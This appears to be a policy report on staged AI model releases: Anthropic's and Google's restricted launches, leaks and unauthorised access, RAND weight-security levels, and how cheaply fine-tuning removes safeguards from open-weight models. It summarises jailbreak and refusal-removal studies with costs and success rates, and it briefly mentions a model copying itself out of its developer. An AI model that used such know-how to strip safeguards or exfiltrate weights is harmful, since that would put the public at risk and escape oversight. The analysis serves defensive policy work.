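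VulnCheck doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested. It traced the discovery of 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. That is reassuring but not conclusive. Attackers may have ignored the flaws because they were of little use, or because fixes were available by the time the flaws became public. The count also leaves out any flaws that partners such as Microsoft found in their own products and fixed quietly. Outsiders cannot see those fixes or any attacks they may have prevented.

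### One model in two forms

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later, it released Fable 5 to the public with filters and kept Mythos 5 for vetted defenders. The earlier limited release had thus given Anthropic time to build the safeguards it considered missing.

It is less clear how well they worked, because researchers at Amazon found a bypass that the limited stage had not exposed. But Anthropic could add a filter against it, which OpenAI could not have done with downloaded copies of GPT-2.

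In the first two months of Glasswing, everyone outside the chosen group had to wait for the whole model, even people who only wanted help with ordinary programming. After the split on 9 June, only people who wanted the filtered abilities had to wait. Defenders' head start could then continue past the launch date, for as long as the filters worked and no other developer offered the same abilities without them.

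Anthropic kept this arrangement through later versions. On 9 November it launched Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. In October it had merged Glasswing with a separate programme for security professionals to create three levels of access (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). The change should help defenders too small or too specialised to have been among the first partners.

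Filters can also block defenders who have not yet been approved, because defenders and attackers often make the same requests, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse the July break-in. A two-form release works well only if approval is quick enough for someone already under attack.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google withheld the whole of Gemini 4 Argon, its first flagship model in nearly a year, from general release. On 30 September 2026, it gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners and joined the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). Google's staff had already been using the model for weeks. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, wrote that safely releasing abilities like the model's "requires a phased approach" (quoted in *Google restricts access to new AI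 model over safety concerns*, Hürriyet Daily News). *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Google gave no date for general release.

The hold lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers to its Gemini app (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*; *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). It also extended its Fairwind programme for defenders to hundreds more partners.

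When Google limited a smaller security model to governments and trusted partners in July, Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that this would give defenders "a head start in finding and fixing critical vulnerabilities". Thirteen days is enough to find many flaws with a strong model, but it is less than the two weeks that Anthropic gave as the average time to write a single patch, and far less than the usual 90 days for disclosure. The partners could have repaired some of their own software in that time, but a volunteer project would have had little chance of doing so.

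Such a short stage is better suited to testing safeguards. Google had designed Argon to refuse help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and planned to collect testers' feedback before widening access. The UK institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 suggests that two weeks may be enough to find an obvious way around those refusals.

Holding its model back longer would have cost Google more than Anthropic's hold cost Anthropic in April. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were already on sale, so Google's customers could use those instead. Attackers could too, although both rivals had restricted their models' strongest hacking abilities. A developer that is catching up can therefore give defenders less time than one that is ahead.

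### Chosen partners and outside checks

Restricted access can give the chosen companies a commercial advantage. They can secure their products before rivals do, learn how to work with a stronger model and use that experience to win customers. Some of the benefit has little to do with shared security. For example, one bank in Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, a use that would also have appealed to banks outside the project. Requiring applicants to secure their systems also favours large companies, but without that requirement a thief could more easily reach the model through a partner. Even with these limits, some people outside the project got unauthorised access to Mythos.

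The partners' advantage is easier to justify when their work protects other people than when they use the model for internal business. Fixing a flaw in a browser or an operating system helps everyone who installs the update, including the partner's competitors. Anthropic has reduced the unfairness by admitting more organisations and by scanning open-source projects for free, but maintainers who receive only reports still depend on Anthropic's choice of what to scan and when.

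The other complaint is that outsiders have to take the developer's word for what the restricted model can do. GPT-2's critics made this complaint in 2019, and it also applied to Argon during its 13 days of restricted access. Google published benchmark scores that put Argon ahead of GPT-6 Astra on several tests, while Bloomberg reported that some Google employees had found the model disappointing. Google called the report inaccurate. Most people could not try Argon for themselves until 13 October.

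Anthropic has partly addressed this problem for its open-source findings by recording a hash of each one in the ledger. A hash is a short code computed from the full details, and changing any detail would change it. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match what it recorded. Anthropic can therefore commit to a claim without telling attackers where the flaw is.

The hash does not show that a flaw is real or serious, and it is weak evidence of when Anthropic found the flaw. The dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. VulnCheck also criticised the ledger's infrequent updates. Outsiders can learn more from the patches, because they can inspect the code and see whether the maintainer agreed that the flaw needed fixing.

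No such record exists for the 10,000 serious flaws that partners had found by May, most of them in software that only its owner can inspect. The project may have had its greatest success with these flaws, since large companies can repair their own code fastest. Each partner could publish how many it had fixed and how long the fixes took without revealing any of the flaws.

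## Can theft, leaks or unauthorised access end the window early?

Yes. A small group of outsiders reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced that only selected partners would get it. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked about a week after Meta announced the model, and the company could not get them back. As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading AI company's own systems. But OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly could not reliably keep out a government's best hackers, and such a theft could stay secret for years.

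News reports use the word "leak" when outsiders learn that a model exists, use it on the developer's servers, or copy its weights. Only copying the weights leaves the developer unable to take back the model itself.

| What outsiders get | Example | Date | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Draft announcement of Claude Mythos | 26 March 2026, 12 days before the official announcement | Decide who may use the model |
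| Use on the developer's servers | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, the day of the announcement | Cut off the users, who keep the answers they received |
| The weights | Meta's LLaMA | 3 March 2023, 7 days after the announcement | Nothing about the copies |

### Knowledge of a model

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left close to 3,000 files in a publicly searchable data store, including a draft blog post about Claude Mythos (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). The draft warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. After Fortune contacted Anthropic, the company called the model "a step change" and confirmed that early-access customers were trying it (Fortune, 2026). Within a week, Anthropic also accidentally exposed the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

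Neither mistake gave anyone the model. The first gave the public more time to decide, because people outside the company learned about Mythos 12 days before its limited release instead of on the same day. Anthropic's staff had by then been using it for 30 days. But rivals and thieves learned at the same time that there was a model worth taking.

### Use without permission

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks and still had access. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group used that person's access and guessed where the model was, partly from information exposed in a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup.

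Anthropic told the news agency AFP that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*). It had found no evidence that the access reached its own systems. Most of the other details come from one anonymous person and documents that Bloomberg saw. The Decoder reports that this person also claimed the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

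If the account is right, Mythos Preview was effectively released to this group on the first day of its limited release. The group reportedly built simple websites and did not attack anyone, so the date of first consequential use did not move. But that depended on the group's restraint, which Anthropic did not control. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did. So for two weeks, some people with no defensive role had a tool that Anthropic meant to give to defenders first.

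David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports Lindner. Suppose 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting in an outsider. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

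if the risks are independent. Each widening of a staged release therefore makes the next leak more likely, even when every new partner is careful.

A contractor's misused login is evidence of weak control over vendors, but we can infer little from it about whether a foreign government has the model, so Lindner's conclusion that China must already have broken in doesn't follow. There is also no sign that the forum group obtained the weights. Anthropic could end the group's access by closing the vendor's route to the model, much as it later switched off Fable 5 for everyone.

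### Weights in other hands

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. This limited release lasted seven days, until someone posted a download link on a public forum on 3 March.

In late January 2024, an anonymous user published a model that performed unusually well for one with downloadable weights. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed on 31 January that it was a compressed copy of one of the company's older models. An employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

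The Meta and Mistral leaks didn't require a break-in, because both companies had already given out copies of their models. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview without receiving its weights, which is why a leak among them did less damage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites press reports on the Meta and Mistral leaks and treats at least one of them, and perhaps both, as a permanent loss of control over a leading model.

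The absence of a confirmed theft since then is only mildly reassuring. RAND notes that most of the advanced groups behind such operations go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovers a theft also has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence that no thief has published a stolen frontier model, but much weaker evidence that no government has a stolen one.

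### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report gives companies and governments a common scale for how well model weights are protected from theft. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and people who worked on information security for the US government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop one more class of attacker than the level below.

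| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who they are | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Skilled individuals, and capable groups with other priorities | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Famous hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
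| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies that can run over 100 such operations a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations these states care about most | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND is less confident about SL5, the top of the scale. It says a system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers in its row, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

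The levels describe a whole system, and one weak point, such as an extra copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, can let a thief bypass every other defence. Companies that save many checkpoints during training face this problem in practice. When OpenAI locked down the research models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, it overlooked one checkpoint for several days.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should include, but not on how to stop governments. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to reduce the number of employees allowed to access the weights to the low tens, but others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

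RAND's estimates of what attackers can do date from 2024, and AI has since made attackers more capable. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. In September 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI and reach its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They did it as a security test, but a criminal group could use the same kind of help. Defences that deserved an SL3 rating in 2024 may not stop the same class of attacker now.

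### Where the companies stand

Companies rarely publish their own RAND security level, so most estimates come from people who have seen their security from inside or nearby. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with security staff from AI companies. In *Security*, a May conference talk, Thiergart (2025) gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that some may have started on SL4, and that others were much further behind.

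In the same month, Anthropic described a new security standard to protect weights against attackers who don't work for a government. It included limits on outgoing data, control over which software runs on employees' devices, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. This roughly matches RAND's SL3, except that SL3 also covers insiders. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its defences were not enough against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques.

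The Financial Times reported in December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

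That is close to Thiergart's estimate from a year and a half earlier. The two assessments used different evidence, so they don't show that security stayed the same. But the models became much more valuable to thieves in that time, and by December both companies also had secret findings about weaknesses in the internet's cryptography. Nobody in these reports puts either company at SL4, the level meant to withstand ordinary operations by state hackers.

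Reaching the top security level, SL5, will take years. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, expertise well ahead of public knowledge and a state's existing access to networks. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft focuses on work that companies have to start early, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chipmakers to add hardware protections.

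Even after all that preparation, the task force allows six months between a company's decision to switch to SL5 and having the protection working. If Anthropic had decided to switch on the day its staff first used Mythos Preview, it would have finished in late August, more than two months after Fable 5 went on sale. A developer therefore has to choose its level of security before it knows what the model can do. Weights are also worth stealing as soon as there is a working checkpoint, so they could be stolen before the developer has test results.

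Strong isolation is easiest before a model is released. The draft standard keeps the network for training and internal use completely separate from outside networks, but customers need to reach the model online. RAND wrote that combining SL5 with a public service would require more research, and Thiergart asked in the 2025 talk whether a company could keep running models at SL5 at all. General release therefore puts the weights at greater risk, even when the developer shares only the model's outputs.

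Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A company that slows down alone bears the whole delay itself, while a theft would also harm people who had no part in the decision. This is a reasonable argument for requiring better security, but it doesn't establish how much to require.

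### How long it takes to copy the weights

Weights are large, which gives defenders some time. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, according to RAND, and the time needed to send them over a network is

time = size of the weights ÷ speed of the connection

Transferring one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second, or about 11.6 days at one megabyte (a million bytes) a second. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, so transferring it would take about an eighth as long.

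| Speed of outgoing data | 130 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 1.7 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 17 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 1.5 days | 11.6 days |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 15 days | 116 days |

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression shortens these times, but they still consider upload limits a straightforward and effective defence.

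A slow connection helps only if someone notices the transfer and stops it. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it combines limits on outgoing data with monitoring, so its security systems can block the traffic if an unusual amount of data starts to leave. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had broken into most of its systems would find it very hard to finish the transfer before being detected.

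At one gigabit a second, a thief could copy an entire one-terabyte model before staff wake up to an alarm. At one megabyte a second, a team that took two days to respond would lose about 17% of the model, too little for a working copy. But two days may be optimistic, since OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. In nine days, a thief sending one megabyte a second would have 78% of the weights and need less than three more days to get the rest.

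A company can also cap the total amount of data that leaves. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, however clever the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) makes this point and explains that a cap is difficult because customers need to receive the model's answers. If 100 million people each receive 10 kilobytes of text a day (under 2,000 words), the service sends out a terabyte every day, which may be at least as much data as a thief would need to copy the entire model.

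The paper's remedy relies on text usually compressing much better than weights. A company could compress the answers and then set a lower cap. It could also put its most capable model behind an even stricter cap and have it send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text for the customer. This would protect the most capable model best, but customers would no longer get text written by that model.

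RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate work. Both sides may be right about different systems. A model that only staff use sends out far less data than one with 100 million customers, so its limit can be much lower. Training across several distant data centres is harder to fit under a limit, because the sites exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues would require companies to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted storage devices, which they concede could make such training infeasible.

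Thiergart and colleagues want these limits built into the hardware, so that they hold even if every other defence fails. The limits would also slow down a model that tried to copy itself out of the company. But they do nothing to stop a person from carrying a storage device out of the building, so the higher levels also require guards, searches and constant supervision.

### What a thief still needs

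To run stolen model weights, a thief also needs enough suitable chips, software that matches the model's design, and engineers who can make them work together. RAND considers the chips and software manageable. The thief might work out the design from the structure of the weights, or steal it separately, since it is much less information and more employees know it.

Running a model also costs far less than building one. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million in computing costs to train GPT-4, and puts the cost of using such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). At that price, $1 million buys at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. Prices for a newer and larger model will differ, and a thief without an efficient data centre would pay more, but the thief would avoid the cost of training the model and the years of research that led to it.

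These needs affect who gains from a theft and how quickly. A government or a large AI company already has chips and engineers, so a theft could give it the capability soon after the transfer ends. A criminal group might have to rent computers, which costs money and leaves traces. If the thief publishes the weights, anyone with the equipment can use them, whatever the thief's own limits. The number of chips also limits what a thief can do with the model. A thief with a few machines could look for software flaws, but would need far more to automate AI research as the developer does.

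Even if the weights are secure, rivals can steal the knowledge of how to build such a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to do so. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a spy can learn some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, which limits on outgoing data would not prevent. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. Unlike someone with stolen weights, a rival who uses either method still has to train a model, so the original developer keeps some of its lead.

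## How fast can outsiders change a model once they have its weights?

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards quickly and cheaply. In 2023, researchers did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200. Doing the same to GLM-5.3, a much stronger Chinese model from 2026, cost about $1,200. Teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks is harder. OpenAI tried this on its own open-weight model in 2025 and added very little hacking ability. Developers can't stop either kind of change after publishing the weights, so they have to find out beforehand what an altered version could do.

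### Why fine-tuning costs so little

The computing power needed to train or fine-tune a model is roughly proportional to

number of parameters × number of tokens processed

For a given model, fine-tuning therefore takes less computing than the original training mostly because it uses less text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained small models on 550 billion tokens, then tried to undo the models' protection by fine-tuning them on 305 million, about 1,800 times less text. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and was a longer attack than any in the earlier studies they compared.

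*Badllama 3* (2024) reports that a single GPU would have needed more than 116 years to train the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, but would need a little over 200 hours to fine-tune it, about 4,600 times less. The fine-tuning figure is an estimate scaled up from a smaller model.

How much this small effort can achieve depends on what the outsider wants to change. Developers add many safeguards in post-training, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge behind the refused answers stays in the weights, so an outsider only has to remove the refusals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that AI researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. If the model never learned a skill, someone has to collect good examples and train it until it improves,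 and the examples may cost more than the computing.

### From Alpaca to Llama 3

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed that a few students could turn raw weights into a useful assistant within weeks. The first LLaMA models could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. On 13 March 2023, 17 days after Meta announced them and 10 days after the weights leaked, a Stanford team published a version that could follow instructions. The team spent under $500 generating 52,000 training examples with an OpenAI model and under $100 on three hours of computing with eight GPUs. Those figures exclude what Meta had spent on LLaMA. In a small blind comparison on everyday tasks, the team's five students preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

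The team switched off its public demo on 21 March because of "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters", according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The code stayed public, and the team had acknowledged at launch that people could bypass its content filter and watermark by training their own version.

After Alpaca added a behaviour that Meta had not yet taught the model, later studies removed behaviour that Meta had deliberately added. Meta invested heavily in safety training for Llama 2-Chat and had people try to misuse the model before release. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid that training with one GPU and less than $200. The largest version then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities.

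*Badllama 3* reports that the computing time needed to remove safeguards fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The drop is partly due to better small models, since the comparison covers models with similar general test scores, and by 2024 a model with 8 billion parameters could match an older one with 65 billion. The 2023 estimate comes from private communication, so the direction of the trend is more certain than the exact figures.

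### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers had usually tested open-weight models by checking how often the released version refused dangerous requests. These studies showed that refusal rates are a poor measure of what a determined outsider could do with a model. OpenAI therefore tested gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025, by trying to make the most dangerous version it could.

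In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods to remove the model's refusals, then to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

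| Test | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | Trained to refuse | Refused almost none |
| Written questions on biological threats | 0%, because it refused to answer | Above the expert baseline of about 20% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below the expert baseline of 54% | Still below it |
| Professional hacking competitions | Below OpenAI's o3 | Slightly better, within the margin of error, and still below o3 |
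| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | 0% | 0% |

The largest gain came on the written biology questions, where the original model had refused to answer. Extra training also improved its biology skills, but not enough to match experts at finding errors in protocols. The original model had refused none of the hacking tasks, so there was little ability to restore there. Most of its hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time or giving up on promising approaches, which hacking practice did not fix. The same training might achieve more with a newer model that is better at long tasks.

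OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had rated below "High", the danger level under "Critical" in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On SecureBio's tests, the two scored about the same. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

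Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best of the four at biology, but on most tests at least one of the Chinese models came close to the version OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the Chinese models, so it probably underestimated what they could do if someone fine-tuned them for misuse.

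This comparison supported the decision to publish, but the study acknowledges a weakness in it. If every developer checks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, a series of small increases can still lead to a very dangerous model. That is a good reason to set an absolute limit as well, as OpenAI did with its High level.

The study may also have underestimated the worst case. Its training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model had only simple tools. The researchers did not try putting back the dangerous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

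At least one other developer has adopted this kind of test. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, ran a worst-case fine-tuning study on its open-weight Inkling models and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. The company concluded in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

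### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learns dangerous facts, an outsider cannot get them from it by removing its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering biology text related to possible weapons out of the training data. They searched for suspicious keywords and, in one version, had a small model review part of the flagged material. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The stricter version removed 8% to 9% of the documents without visibly lowering performance on tests unrelated to biology.

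Outsiders could undo earlier safeguards with several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, where each step updates the weights once. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the kind of biology text removed from their training data. They also stayed protected when the researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopedia articles, as a business might do with its own documents. Fine-tuning on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard, added after training, that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous material.

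The protection failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer along with the question, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. A person could read an easily found passage without the model, so this weakness matters more if the model can combine many passages or explain what a novice would not understand.

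O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, since the biology texts and test questions they used cost their creators over $200,000. Filtering might therefore turn an attack that costs a few hundred dollars into one that needs expensive expert work, though nobody has established how much data an attacker would need.

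The experiment used models with 6.9 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts, so the result may not hold for a frontier model. The filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction.

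Filtering training data seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents. In other studies, it did not reliably prevent general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Hacking ability is probably also hard to filter out, because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, and removing that knowledge would make the model worse at coding.

### Altered versions of the 2026 models

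Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, released two of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the first, GLM-5.2, released in June, refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of a set of technical tasks that involved building attacks. CAISI did not test a version with the trained refusals removed, so it described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

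Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only selected security partners had access during this time. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

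GLM-5.3's safeguards did not last long. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in an analysis by Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In a separate test, the model complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed, Stokel-Walker reports. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of the removal at about $1,200. The model was also capable at hacking, and built complete attacks on a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but CAISI had also warned that people who run open-weight models themselves can get around the safeguards.

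Many people who want an altered model can download one that someone else has made. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator advertised for offensive hacking. The original weights had come out at the end of August, so the altered version appeared within about six weeks, possibly much sooner. Other altered versions were still available in November, including one that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests by its creator's count. Stokel-Walker also found altered versions of two other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1. In July, Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed.

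An altered model is not necessarily meant for crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says it simply "turns a model into an answering machine". Defenders can also need a model that does not refuse, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in. But Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, distinguishes between a determined criminal removing the safeguards and a platform offering the result to everyone.

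On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This counts against the most alarming predictions. But the weights had been available for less than six weeks, and Z.ai cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, so misuse could go unnoticed for some time.

GLM-5.3 also shows that targeted training can make a strong model better at hacking. Z.ai had it practise in controlled environments, and in another Anthropic test it took full control of the target program in 4% of the tasks, while GLM-5.2 did so in none. But Z.ai is a developer with its own training system, so this result does not show that an outsider with a million dollars could do the same.

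### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies examples, and the developer trains the model and keeps the altered weights on its own servers. The developer can inspect the examples, test the altered model, monitor how the customer uses it and shut it down.

These checks can fail. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) reports that researchers removed the model's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for an estimated cost of under $245. Lermen and colleagues spent about as much on Llama 2, so hosting did not make the attack much more expensive. But OpenAI could delete the altered model and tighten its checks for later customers.

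Thinking Machines Lab suggests that a developer could offer hosted fine-tuning before publishing a model's weights. The developer could then see what outsiders can do with the model while it can still decide not to publish. It would probably learn more from honest customers than from criminals, who have good reason to wait for a copy that nobody monitors.

### The last decision

Publication is a developer's last chance to keep an open-weight model out of outsiders' hands. If the developer has tested only the version it plans to publish, it does not yet know what an altered version could do. Its decision time for the altered model may then be zero or negative, even if it has held the original for months.

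How the developer uses the hold also matters. Z.ai spent part of its two weeks strengthening safeguards that outsiders could later remove for about $1,200. But its security partners could use that time to find and fix flaws in their software, and those repairs would still protect people after someone altered the model.

A worst-case test also takes up time before release, because the developer needs a nearly finished model to attack. OpenAI used a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss, which let it finish the test in time. Even a thorough test covers only the methods, tools and data available at the time, while copies of the weights may stay in use for years. A developer that finds its altered model just below a danger level should hesitate to release the weights, because a better fine-tuning method could later push the model over that level.

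## How soon do others have the same capability?

Open-weight models have mostly matched the best publicly available models within two to ten months, depending on the skill and on what counts as a match. Rival companies with closed models can be much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, and the two models were close in hacking ability. A developer that holds back a model can therefore delay a capability only by the capability lag, which is the time until someone else builds it.

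### Adding the lag to the hold

Published estimates count the lag from a model's public release, because outsiders seldom know when the developer finished it. To count from completion, one has to add the time the developer held the model. If a developer holds a finished model for three months, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the total is

3 + 4 = 7 months

For the first three months, only the developer has the capability. For the next four months, other people can use it, but only through the developer's servers and filters.

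Holding a model back longer does not always delay the date when others have the same capability. A rival who works independently will finish on the same date whether or not the first model is on sale, but a rival who trains on the first model's answers has to wait for its release.

| Time held | Independent rival catches up | Rival who needs the released model catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months after completion | 7 months after completion |
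| 5 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 11 months |

Real rivals fall somewhere in between, since they do their own research and also learn from released models.

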